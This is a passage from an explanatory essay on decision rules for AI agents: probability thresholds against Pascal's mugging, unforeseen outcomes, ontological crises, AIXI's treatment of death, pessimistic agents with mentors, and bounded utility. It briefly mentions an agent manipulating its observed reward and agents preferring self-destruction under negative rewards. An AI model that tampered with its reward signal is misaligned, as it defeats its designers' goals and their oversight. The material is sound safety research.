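In state discounting, the agent ignores improbable states of the world, such as the machine drawing number 50, instead of improbable outcomes. It groups numbers into one state if the payoffs it is comparing don't depend on which of them is drawn. It then deletes states whose probability is below the threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities, averages the utilities and breaks ties by ordinary expected utility. When comparing A and B, it ignores numbers 50 and 51 under both options. This leaves A and B tied, so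 the agent chooses B, which has the higher ordinary expected utility.

State discounting also has a problem with how possibilities are divided, because four fires that cost slightly different amounts count as four states. The agent must also decide which options to compare when it groups states, and Kosonen finds problems with each of three answers.

The agent could compare options two at a time. Suppose the threshold is 2 in 100 and the agent has three new options. Red pays $1,000 on numbers 1 and 2 and nothing otherwise. Blue always pays $10. Green pays $1,000 on number 1 and $1 otherwise.

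- Red against Blue: numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a 2 in 100 chance, which just counts. Red is worth 20 and Blue 10, so the agent prefers Red.
- Blue against Green: only number 1 stands apart, and the agent ignores it. Blue is worth 10 and Green 1, so the agent prefers Blue.
- Green against Red: number 1 pays the same under both and number 2 doesn't, so they are separate states, and the agent ignores both. Green is worth 1 and Red nothing, so the agent prefers Green.

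These preferences are circular, like those of Omohundro's driver.

The agent could instead group the states once for all the available options. When Red, Blue and Green are available, it ignores numbers 1 and 2 and picks Blue. Without Green, numbers 1 and 2 merge into one state that the agent does not ignore, so it switches to Red. Its choice between Red and Blue therefore depends on whether Green is available, even though it would not choose Green.

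Finally, the agent could compare each option separately with doing nothing. Adding or removing options then makes no difference. But the agent again ignores different numbers under different options, so it values A at 5.05 and B at 5, as it did under lexical discounting.

Comparing options in pairs or all together also goes wrong when separate events decide the payoffs. Kosonen gives A and B the same chances as before but settles each with its own coin. A pays $10 on heads (50%), nothing on tails (49%) and $100 if the coin lands on its edge (1%). B pays the same amounts, but with chances of 49%, 49% and 2%. The threshold is again 3 in 100, so the agent ignores every state in which either coin lands on its edge, and it prefers A. Yet B offers the same 51% chance of at least $10 and twice the chance of $100. Under these versions, the agent's preference depends on which event produces each payoff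 as well as on how likely the payoff is.

### Discounting by accumulated probability

The rules that Kosonen finds most plausible use the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, or at least as badly, instead of the probability of each separate outcome. These cumulative probabilities barely change when a fire is listed as four separate outcomes instead of one.

Stochastic discounting works this way. The agent takes the smallest possible gain and multiplies it by the probability of gaining at least that much. It then adds the step up to the next gain, multiplied by the probability of gaining at least that larger amount, and so on up the list until the probability falls below the threshold. If u₁, u₂, … are the gains in order of size and P₁, P₂, … the probabilities of gaining at least that much, the value of the gains is

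P₁ × u₁ + P₂ × (u₂ − u₁) + … + Pₘ × (uₘ − uₘ₋₁)

where Pₘ is the last probability that reaches the threshold. The agent treats losses the same way and adds the two totals. Any gain above uₘ counts as if it were uₘ, so the rule amounts to a cap on utility that the agent sets afresh for each option.

Options A and B are both worth 0.51 × 10 = 5.1 on this calculation, because the step from $10 to $100 is too unlikely to count. The tie-break then correctly selects B.

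To separate gains from losses, the agent needs a zero point. Suppose the threshold is 0.02, and a gamble loses $1,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise gains $10. The alternative is $1 for certain. If the agent measures changes from what it already has, it ignores the loss, values the gamble at $9.90 and takes it.

If the agent has $2,000 and measures total wealth, it is certain to end up with at least $1,000. It then values the gamble at $1,000 + 0.99 × $1,010 ≈ $2,000 and refuses it, because taking the sure dollar would leave it with $2,001. With no savings, it would accept the gamble.

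Measuring totals can also make the agent vulnerable to the mugger again. If Pascal thinks he has a fair chance of going to heaven anyway, a vast reward is not an improbable outcome for him, so the rule doesn't let him ignore the mugger's promise. Measuring changes avoids this, but Kosonen notes that it must sometimes lead the agent to reject an option with better chances at every level.

Tail discounting needs no zero point. Kosonen takes it from Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. With threshold ε, the agent proceeds as follows:

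1. Arrange the outcomes from worst to best.
2. Remove the worst ε and the best ε of the probability, cutting an outcome in two if the boundary runs through it.
3. Rescale what is left by dividing by 1 − 2ε, and average the utilities.
4. Break any tie by ordinary expected utility.

In the warehouse deal, with ε at 1 in 1,000, this halves the 1 in 500 probability of fire and lowers the probability of the good outcome from 0.998 to 0.997. The value is (0.001 × (−10,000) + 0.997 × 5)/0.998 ≈ −5.03, so the owner refuses.

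A closely related rule, tail truncation, keeps the probability in the tails but limits utility to the levels where the tails begin. A result in the worst tail therefore counts as only as bad as one at the boundary. The single fire still counts at its full cost, because the boundary falls within the range of outcomes in which the fire occurs.

| Rule | Value of the deal with one kind of fire | Value with four slightly different fires |
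|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | −15.01 | −15.01 |
| Naive or lexical discounting | −15.01 | 5 |
| State discounting | −15.01 | 5 |
| Stochastic discounting | −15.01 | −15.01 |
| Tail discounting | −5.03 | −5.03 |
| Tail truncation | −15.01 | −15.01 |

Stochastic and tail discounting also avoid the dominance violations in the examples with numbers and coins, but they violate the independence axiom. They also leave the agent indifferent to how bad the ignored part of a risk is, except in a tie. If the total risk of fire were 1 in 2,000, a warehouse owner who used either rule would store the fireworks whether a fire would mean a loss of 10,000 units or 10 billion.

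An agent can keep a simpler discounting rule and add dominance as a separate step. It first removes any option that another option dominates, then applies the rule to the rest. Kosonen thinks this looks ad hoc, but grants that some people may accept the extra complexity for a better fit with their intuitions.

### The case for a threshold

All of these rules have some odd results, so their defenders need a reason to ignore small probabilities at all. Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that rationality does not require anyone to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. He was trying to make sense of the Pasadena game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even.

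The chance of needing n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so the terms of the expected payoff are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Their sum in this order is about 0.69, but reordering them can produce any total, and nothing about the game makes one order the right one.

Smith's remedy, Truncation, leaves a finite number of terms, so their sum is the same in any order. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, only the first nine tosses count, and the game is worth about 75 cents after rescaling.

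Smith concludes that ignoring small probabilities is permissible but not obligatory. On that view, an agent could rationally keep or delete its threshold for ignoring them. He also thinks the threshold can differ between situations and might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Pascal's mugging is such a gamble, so his argument does not clearly justify refusing to pay the mugger.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that people ought to discount very small probabilities to zero, however much is at stake, because people who maximize expected utility will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason. For example, someone who pays every mugger who promises a large enough reward will die penniless, even though each payment had high expected utility.

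Monton accepts that discounting can violate dominance and proposes adding dominance as a separate requirement. He replies that expected utility theory has the same weakness. Hitting one exact point with a dart has probability zero, so a prize for doing it adds nothing to a game's expected utility, even though the game is better with the prize than without it.

Sotala's forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* starts from the usual justification for valuing a gamble at its average payoff. A 10% chance of a dollar is worth ten cents because someone who takes many such chances will average about ten cents per chance. The justification fails for an offer to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives that has a 10⁻²¹ chance of being kept. A person who accepted one such offer every second for 60 years would accept about 1.9 billion, and the chance that even one would pay off is about 2 in a trillion.

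Sotala therefore proposes ignoring a probability if

number of such deals in a lifetime × probability < 1

and illustrates this with a lifetime of 1,000 units of time. Action A takes 1 unit and pays off a third of the time, with an expected utility of 2 per attempt. It should pay off about 333 times, so it counts and yields 2,000 in total. Action C takes 5 units and pays off 1 time in 100, with an expected utility of 20. It should pay off twice and yields 4,000. Action B takes 3 units and has an astronomically large expected utility, but its chance of success is 1 in 100 trillion. It should pay off far less than once, so it scores zero, and C is best.

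This threshold falls as the agent's expected lifetime grows. An agent that expects to make 1,000 deals of a given kind ignores chances below 1 in 1,000, and one that expects to make a million ignores only chances below 1 in a million. An agent that modified itself to last longer would have to lower its threshold to keep following the same rule.

Sotala admits that a cut-off of one expected occurrence is probably too high, since people who followed it would not wear seat belts. A reader made the same point with what he called the Inverse Lottery. Ten thousand people take tickets and each receives $1, except one person chosen at random, who must pay $20,000. Everyone who ignores a chance of 1 in 10,000 will take part, and the organizer makes $10,001.

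With a lower cut-off, such as one expected occurrence in a thousand lifetimes, the agent would still wear a seat belt. But the same reader complained that anyone who picks a lower number is just declaring Pascal's mugging solved.

### Isaacs's objection

Isaacs (2016) argued in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* that ignoring small probabilities leads to bad outcomes over a series of choices. Suppose a ball will stop in one of 2,000 slots on a wheel, and an agent receives one offer for each slot. Each offer gives the agent 1 unit now but takes away 10,000 units if the ball stops in that slot. An agent that ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 and considers the offers one at a time will ignore the possible loss each time and accept every offer. It gains 2,000 units but is certain to lose 10,000, for a net loss of 8,000.

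According to Kosonen, Smith and Monton reply that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. Together, the 2,000 offers are a sure loss of 8,000, which no probability threshold would exclude. The reply also explains why people wear seat belts. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post on tiny chances of huge payoffs, treats wearing one as a commitment that reduces a person's overall risk, so the tiny risk on any one trip is irrelevant.

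The reply moves the division problem from outcomes to choices. The warehouse owner needed to know which fires count as one outcome, and the agent at the wheel needs to know which offers count as one choice. People may recognize similar choices without a definition, but an agent that runs on a program needs one. A narrow definition leaves the agent vulnerable to the wheel, while a very broad one covers everything the agent will ever do, so it is then choosing a plan for its whole life.

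The same question arises when different agents make the choices. In an example from the summary of Kosonen's work, an asteroid is approaching, and many people can each launch a cheap defense that is very unlikely to work. Launching all of them would almost certainly stop the asteroid, but people who ignore small chances won't launch any. Kosonen suggests considering what the defenders could achieve as a group. A commenter replied that each defender controls only one launch, so it is unclear why the group's chances should matter to someone who cares only about the results of her own choice. An agent that will make all 2,000 choices at the wheel itself has a better reason to consider them together.

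### Where to put the line

Nicolaus Bernoulli could not say where the threshold should be, and later choices still look arbitrary. Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician, chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's risk of dying on a given day and a 37-year-old's. Monton puts his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he is willing to ignore the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row. Pascal's estimate of 1 in 10 quadrillion is not far below Monton's threshold. If Pascal's estimate had been ten times higher, Monton's rule would not have let him ignore the mugger's offer.

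Monton accepts that the choice of probability threshold is subjective, within reason. Kosonen thinks this may be acceptable when people make decisions about their own lives, but less so when they judge which of two options is morally better.

A sharp probability cutoff also makes behavior change abruptly. One of Sotala's readers imagined an enormous disaster that recurs at a fixed interval. A person who expects to live 80 years would ignore it if it came every 80.01 years but devote her life to preventing it if it came every 79.99. Another reader considered gradually discounting small probabilities instead, but noticed that when the stakes are high enough, the disaster still dominates the decision until its weight is almost zero, so the abrupt change just moves to a lower probability. A third thought the abrupt change would disappear if people accounted for their uncertainty about how long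 they will live, since the chance of surviving to a given age falls smoothly.

Other defenses try to derive the threshold from the agent's circumstances instead of choosing a number. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that there are sometimes good epistemic reasons to round a very low probability down to zero. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* discusses an approach based on the agent's uncertainty about how much value the world will contain whatever it does. The agent has to take a gamble only if doing so doesn't lower the chance of reaching any given level of total value. When the agent is uncertain enough about that background value, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of a huge prize may fail this test, because playing gives up a little value and so slightly lowers the chance of reaching some ordinary level. The agent may then turn the gamble down even though taking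 it has higher expected utility. The threshold depends on the shape of the agent's uncertainty, so it would change as the agent learned more about the world.

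## Outcomes the agent has not foreseen

Each rule for ignoring improbable outcomes compares an outcome's probability with a threshold. The rules therefore cannot be applied to unforeseen outcomes, which the agent's model of the world does not contain or cannot describe, because the agent has no probability for them.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this predicament limited awareness. In their simplified version of a decision from 1920s Australia, a conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth that might eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers two possibilities, that the moth eats the cactus and that it doesn't. It does not occur to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself.

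Suppose she had thought of this and put the chance at 1 in 5,000. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 would then tell her to ignore it. As things are, she ignores it without applying any rule, and she would do so even if the real chance were one in three. Deleting the threshold would bring the 1-in-5,000 risk back into her calculation, but no change to a threshold can bring in a possibility she has never thought of. (The real moth wiped out the cactus, but some other pest controls introduced to Australia turned out badly.)

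Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if it could take that possibility into account without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. An agent can therefore be unaware of a possibility because it is absent-minded or because nobody has thought of that possibility yet, as with global warming in the early days of industry.

### The catch-all

An agent may suspect that it has missed something. It can then add a catch-all to its list of possibilities, meaning "something else happens".

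Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all can stand for every possibility the agent doesn't know, because the agent would need to grasp the full set of possibilities before it could subtract the ones it knows. They prefer a narrower catch-all, which covers whatever the agent thinks it may have left out and might be able to describe later. An agent that doesn't suspect it has left anything out has no catch-all. An outside observer could model such an agent as giving the catch-all zero probability, but the agent has never made that judgment.

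In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends catch-alls against the charge that they are defective. On her view, when an agent becomes aware of a possibility, this means it learns to distinguish cases it previously lumped together, and the ordinary theory of probabilistic belief can handle this without changes.

An agent with a catch-all for unforeseen outcomes has to give it a probability and a utility. Experience can help with the probability, since new technologies have often had effects that nobody predicted. The utility is harder to estimate because nobody can describe the outcomes in advance.

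Steele and Stefánsson's main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, which nobody has tried on the necessary scale. A policy-maker might prefer spraying under every possibility she can list and still decide against it because of what she can't list. Suppose spraying is 10 units better than not spraying in all the listed cases, which have a combined probability of 0.95, and the catch-all has the remaining 0.05. She breaks even if spraying is 190 units worse, on average, in the unlisted cases:

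0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−190) = 0

If she expects anything worse than that from a surprise, she should not spray.

She might decide to give the catch-all no weight because she knows nothing about it, but each way of doing so makes an assumption about the surprises:

- If she sets the difference between spraying and not spraying to zero in the unlisted cases, she assumes that surprises will be no worse with the particles than without them. Spraying is then 9.5 units better.
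- If she deletes the catch-all and rescales the other probabilities, she assumes that the advantage of spraying will be the same in the unlisted cases as in the listed ones. Spraying is then 10 units better.
- If she gives every unlisted outcome a utility of zero, her decision may depend on where she put the zero point of her scale, as it did when an agent set the utility of an improbable disaster to zero.

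A threshold doesn't settle whether the agent ignores unforeseen outcomes either, because that depends on whether it counts them together. Each surprise may have a probability far below 1 in 1,000, but the chance of some surprise is 1 in 20. Tail discounting avoids this problem for known outcomes by ranking them from worst to best, but it can't do so for outcomes the agent has no way to rank.

### When a new possibility comes to light

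The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 for revising beliefs when awareness grows, which they called Reverse Bayesianism. As Steele and Stefánsson state it, if A and B are mutually exclusive possibilities that the agent already knew about, and both had positive probability, then

old probability of A / old probability of B = new probability of A / new probability of B

Suppose a tenant thinks her rent has a 0.6 chance of rising and a 0.4 chance of not rising. She then realizes that her landlord might sell the apartment, and gives this a probability of 0.2. The other two probabilities should fall to 0.48 and 0.32, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. The idea is that learning of a new possibility should change only the beliefs it bears on. Ordinary updating on evidence is similarly conservative.

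This rule can make an agent with a threshold start ignoring one outcome just because it has thought of another. Suppose the tenant's 0.6 included a probability of 0.0011 that her rent would double. It would fall to 0.00088 when she thought of the sale, because her rent can't double if the apartment is no longer for rent. With a threshold of 0.001, she would then ignore the risk of a doubled rent. A catch-all can prevent this. If she had reserved 0.25 for "something else", she could take the 0.2 for the sale from there and leave her other probabilities alone.

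Steele and Stefánsson argue that Reverse Bayesianism can't be a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility may be evidence about old ones. Suppose your partner says she will be working late, but that evening you see her going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Then another friend points out that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which you hadn't considered. An affair should now seem less likely relative to an innocent friendship, so the ratio of their probabilities changes, contrary to Reverse Bayesianism. Similarly, once Einstein explained special relativity, physicists who had never thought of it had good reason to change their minds about how the speed of light would vary between observers.

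A defender of the rule could reply that the physicists' old claims about light were different propositions from the new ones, even though the words were the same. Steele and Stefánsson find this reply ad hoc, though they accept that the rule may hold in the restricted settings its supporters designed it for.

### When the whole model changes

Reverse Bayesianism deals with probabilities, but the agent also needs utilities for its new possibilities. The problem is worse if the agent replaces its entire model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, and its new model may not mention atoms. Its utility function still gives a number to every state of the old model, but the agent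 no longer thinks the world is ever in one of those states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model uses to describe the world.

Designers could avoid the crisis by defining utility over what the agent observes, since the possible sequences of observations stay the same when the model changes. Everitt and colleagues did this in their theorem on goal preservation, so the theorem does not cover how to translate a goal from one model to another. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because designers usually care about changes in the world, and an agent may manipulate its observed reward instead, as the chess agent could.

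De Blanc's alternative is to translate the old utility function into the new model. Each of his models has a finite number of hidden states. The model gives the probability of moving from any state to any other under each action, and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent has the same possible actions and observations in both models.

The translation gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. To find a good translation, de Blanc also uses a second one in the opposite direction and checks how well each model can simulate the other:

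1. Translate a state of the new model into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate the prediction back into the new model.
4. Measure how far it is from the new model's own prediction.

De Blanc applies the same test in the other direction, and uses a similar test to compare the two models' predictions of what the agent will observe. The best pair of translations has the smallest total error. Error is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other.

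De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. His program searched for a translation by making small improvements to a random starting point. The best result from ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second cell with the old second and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

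Suppose the agent gave zero utility to any state that its old utility function did not cover. All five cells would get zero, because they all belong to the new model, and the agent would have no reason to go anywhere. A programmer might instead give zero only to the middle cell, which has no clear counterpart. That makes no difference to de Blanc's agent. But if the four old cells had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the translation would give the new ones about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, while the zero default would give them 0, 1, 0, 2 and 3. The agent would then value the middle of the corridor the same as the left end.

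### Is it still the same goal?

The right end of the four-cell corridor is also the cell three steps from the left end. In the five-cell corridor these are different cells, and the old utility function does not determine which one the agent should want. De Blanc thinks the right end is the most plausible answer but allows that, at a stretch, the agent might stand one step short of it.

De Blanc's method looks for a translation that preserves the agent's predictions, which may not be enough to preserve what it cares about. An agent might want a coin in a sealed box to be heads up, even though nothing it can do will affect the coin and nothing it sees will ever depend on it. A translation that swaps heads and tails would preserve the agent's predictions as well as one that doesn't, but it would reverse the agent's goal. The method can't use the labels "heads" and "tails" to choose between these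 translations, because de Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models.

"The same goal" has a clear meaning when two models have the same structure and only one translation between them fits. As the models become less alike, there may be several reasonable translations that lead to different behavior. A realistic agent uses its old utility function to compare successors, but the agent cannot use that function to choose between translations, because it would first have to translate the function. An agent could therefore sincerely try to preserve its goal and still have no fact by which to determine which successor had preserved it.

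De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He also considers using a single model in which the programmer gives utilities to only some states and the agent generalizes to the rest. The agent could give those a default utility of zero, but the corridor example suggests that this is often a poor choice.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

A version of the same problem arises for Hutter's AIXI, the central model in the mathematical theory of universal artificial intelligence. AIXI is an idealized agent that no computer could run. It considers every hypothesis about its environment that a certain broad class of programs can express, and it gives more weight to simpler ones. Some of these programs eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The probabilities that such a hypothesis gives to the possible next observations may add up to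 0.9, for example, instead of 1.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it makes no more observations and takes no more actions. AIXI's formula for expected reward has no term for this case. They prove that the agent therefore behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero, although nobody chose that value.

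The choice matters because the value of death stays at zero when the other rewards change. Suppose an agent will live for ten more steps if it takes a safe action, with an expected total reward of 7.1. It prefers this to certain death, which is worth 0. If its designers subtract 1 from the reward at each step, the safe action is worth −2.9 and death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death when rewards lie between 0 and 1, unless none of its actions has any value. They also prove that it seeks death whenever it can if rewards are negative. In an ordinary model with no missing probability, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the agent's preferences. Designers can restore this property by adding an explicit death state whose reward shifts with the others.

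Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safeguard, since an agent that received them would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose dangers of its own.

They also found that an agent that survives becomes more confident that it is safe. Suppose it starts with equal confidence in two hypotheses that differ only in that one has a 10% chance of death at each step. After it survives 20 steps, the risky hypothesis is only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 times as likely as the safe one. The agent can never observe its own death, the only event that would favor the risky hypothesis. AIXI's estimate of the chance of death on the path it follows therefore tends to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

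### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A hypothesis may stop predicting simply because it is a bad predictor. They therefore propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. A hypothesis then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations.

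To compute a value from the set, they use the Choquet integral, which builds up the total in layers, much like stochastic discounting but without a threshold. Suppose the agent has ten steps left and the reward at each step is always 0.2, 0.6 or 1, so its total can't be lower than 2. A risky action leads to a total of 10 with probability 0.5, 6 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.1. The last 0.1 is missing. The agent is sure of the first 2 units, since every continuation provides at least that much. It has a 0.8 probability of the next 4 and a 0.5 probability of the 4 after that:

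2 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.2

This equals the lowest expected utility of any distribution in the set. The distribution with that utility puts all the missing probability on the worst continuation, which gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.2.

Another option is normalization, which roughly means disregarding hypotheses that have stopped predicting and rescaling the rest. In this example it divides by 0.9.

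| Option and treatment of missing probability | Value | Value after subtracting 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, death with reward zero | 7.0 | −2.0 |
| Risky action, ignorance with worst continuation | 7.2 | −2.8 |
| Risky action, normalization | 7.78 | −2.22 |
| Safe action, nothing missing | 7.1 | −2.9 |

Under the death reading, the agent prefers the safe action before the subtraction and the risky one afterwards. Under the other two treatments, it prefers the risky action both times, because their values shift with the scale.

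If 0 is a possible reward at every step and no reward is negative, the worst continuation is a string of zeros. The ignorance reading then gives the same values as the death reading, which Wyeth and Hutter prove in general. This recovers AIXI's usual formula as a special case, without any reference to death.

When 0 is not a possible reward, the two readings can lead to different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. On the death reading, always taking action 1 has a value of 1 and always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3. On the ignorance reading, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, so always taking action 2 guarantees a total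 of 1 plus an expected 1/3, for a value of 4/3. The agent therefore chooses action 2, which is a mistake if the interaction really does end.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Giving the catch-all the value of the worst continuation is a choice, just as giving it zero is, although it has the advantage of not depending on where the utility scale starts. It also requires a worst continuation to exist. If utility has no lower limit, any missing probability makes the worst case infinitely bad, and the agent cannot compare two options that both leave something unpredicted.

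### Preparing for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies worst-case reasoning to whole models of the world. Its agent keeps the most probable models, adding them in order of probability until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It drops the rest and chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across the kept models is highest.

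Suppose there are four models, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and β is 0.95. The agent keeps the first three. If a plan has expected rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in those models, the agent values it at 0.1. It prefers a plan that would earn 0.4 in all three, even though the first plan has a much higher average. A model with a probability of only 0.08 can therefore determine the agent's choice, but the agent ignores the model with a probability of 0.02.

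Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human, who sometimes chooses its actions. The agent is more likely to ask for help when it thinks the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan would. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it asking for help falls to zero.

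Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Take some disaster E, and consider a model that is identical to the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E has not happened, this disaster model makes the same predictions as the truth, so no evidence can count against it in comparison. If the agent keeps the model in its set, any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will do something else or ask the mentor. If w is the initial probability of the disaster model, the chance that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

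1 − (1 − β)/w

The designers do not have to know what E is, but the agent must drop very little probability. If w is one in a million and the agent drops models with a combined probability of up to one in 10 million, the guarantee is 90%. If it may drop up to one in a million, the guarantee falls to zero. A probability threshold high enough to remove the disaster model would therefore also remove the protection.

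The result also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that the models are rich enough for the agent to detect E. It therefore protects against disasters the designers failed to foresee, provided the agent's models can represent them. The conservationist's model had no state in which the moth became a pest, so taking the worst case over its states would not have accounted for that outcome.

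## Whether such rules can be expressed as expected utility

Expected utility depends on the agent's utilities, its probabilities, and the rule for combining them. Designers can protect the agent from Pascal's mugger by changing any of the three. If they change only the utilities or the probabilities, the agent still maximizes expected utility, and it can have the usual reasons to preserve its goal. A probability threshold changes the combining rule, and no choice of utilities can reproduce its effects.

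### A limit on utility

Any utility function, bounded or not, produces preferences over finite lotteries that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Designers can therefore limit utility without giving up any of them. For an agent that values happy lives, they might use

u(n) = n/(n + 1,000,000)

where n is the number of lives. A million lives are worth 0.5, 9 million are worth 0.9, and no number is worth as much as 1. Since one life is worth about a millionth, a chance of less than one in a million is never worth a life, whatever the prize.

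This agent still gives small probabilities some weight. It would pay the mugger up to 10⁻¹⁶ units for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of the best possible outcome. Kosonen notes that a mugger who kept returning might eventually take everything. But the agent has no reason to remove the limit, because it judges its successors by a utility function that includes the limit.

The disadvantages appear near the limit, where extra lives add almost nothing to utility. Saving a billion lives for certain is worth about 0.999001, so the agent prefers it to a 99.9% chance of saving any larger number. Kosonen describes worse cases, taken from Beckstead and Thomas. Suppose a coin toss will produce a quadrillion happy lives on heads and one headache on tails, and a headache lowers utility by a hundredth of what a first life adds. The agent would not accept a second headache on tails for any number of extra lives on heads,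 because those lives could add only a billionth of a unit and the headache would subtract ten times that. If utility also has a lower limit, one more lollipop on tails can make up for a vast number of extra miserable lives on heads.

The agent's choices also depend on how good the world already is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that history has contained a billion happy lives and a 10% chance that it has contained none. One option creates a trillion lives in the first case, and the other creates 100,000 lives in the second case. The agent values these options at about 0.0009 and 0.009, so it chooses a 10% chance of creating 100,000 lives over a 90% chance of creating a trillion.

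Kosonen's own objection concerns ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better overall if it has better prospects for someone and no worse prospects for anyone else. She shows that an agent violates this principle if it ranks outcomes by total well-being but uses a bounded utility function. Suppose Alice is the only person, and the agent values a total well-being of W at W/(W + 1). Alice can have a well-being of 1 for certain or an even chance of 1.6 or 0.5. The gamble has the higher average, 1.05, so it is better for Alice if only her average well-being matters. But the agent values the gamble at about 0.47 and the certain option at 0.5, so it chooses the option that is worse for her, even though nobody else is affected.

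One might object that Alice's interests follow the same curve, which would make the gamble bad for her too. Kosonen replies with a case that includes other people. The gamble is now an even chance of 3 and 0.5, which is better for Alice than the certain option even on that curve (0.54 against 0.5). Other people will have a total well-being of 99 if Alice would win and 0 if she would lose, whichever option the agent picks. Her possible gain therefore adds almost nothing to the agent's utility, which is already close to its limit in that case, while her possible loss still counts in full because the others' total is 0. The agent values the gamble at 0.66 and the certain option at 0.75, so it picks the certain option.

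Such conflicts exist whatever Alice's attitude to risk, provided that overall value has an upper and a lower limit. If the agent never objected to an even chance of gaining or losing one unit, however high the total, each extra unit would add at least as much value as the one before, so value would have no upper limit.

Probability thresholds also violate ex ante Pareto. Suppose someone fires a gun into the air above a crowd of 5,000 people who enjoy the noise, and the bullet will hit one of them at random. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, each person can ignore their 1 in 5,000 risk, so the shot is better for everyone, even though it is certain to injure somebody. Kosonen concludes that the principle favors neither remedy over the other.

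Designers who limit utility must also choose the limit. Pascal can refuse a mugger with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest if no outcome is worth more than 10¹⁶ wallets, but he needs a limit of 10¹⁰ wallets to refuse a mugger who seems a million times more credible. In the comments on *Anti-Pascaline agent*, a forum post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, one reader complained that nobody has a way to calculate the right limit. If it is too low, the agent will pass up things that some people value enormously, such as humanity spreading across the universe.

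### When expected utility does not exist

Without a limit, the agent may have no expected utilities to compare. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered an agent faced with a box that takes in a whole number and returns another. The agent has tried some inputs. It gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits the results, and its utility depends on what the box returns. De Blanc proved that if the utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any untried input is undefined. The proof goes as follows:

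1. List all computer programs in order, and let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs returns for the untried input. B grows so fast that it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often.
2. Turn each program that returns an answer into a hypothesis that fits everything the agent has seen, but which says that the untried input will produce a utility at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's answer.
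3. Assume that the probabilities of these hypotheses never fall below some positive computable function. They then can't shrink fast enough to keep up with B.
4. For infinitely many hypotheses, probability times utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many such terms never settles on a finite total.

A bounded utility function always gives a finite total, so a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities under these assumptions if and only if it is bounded.

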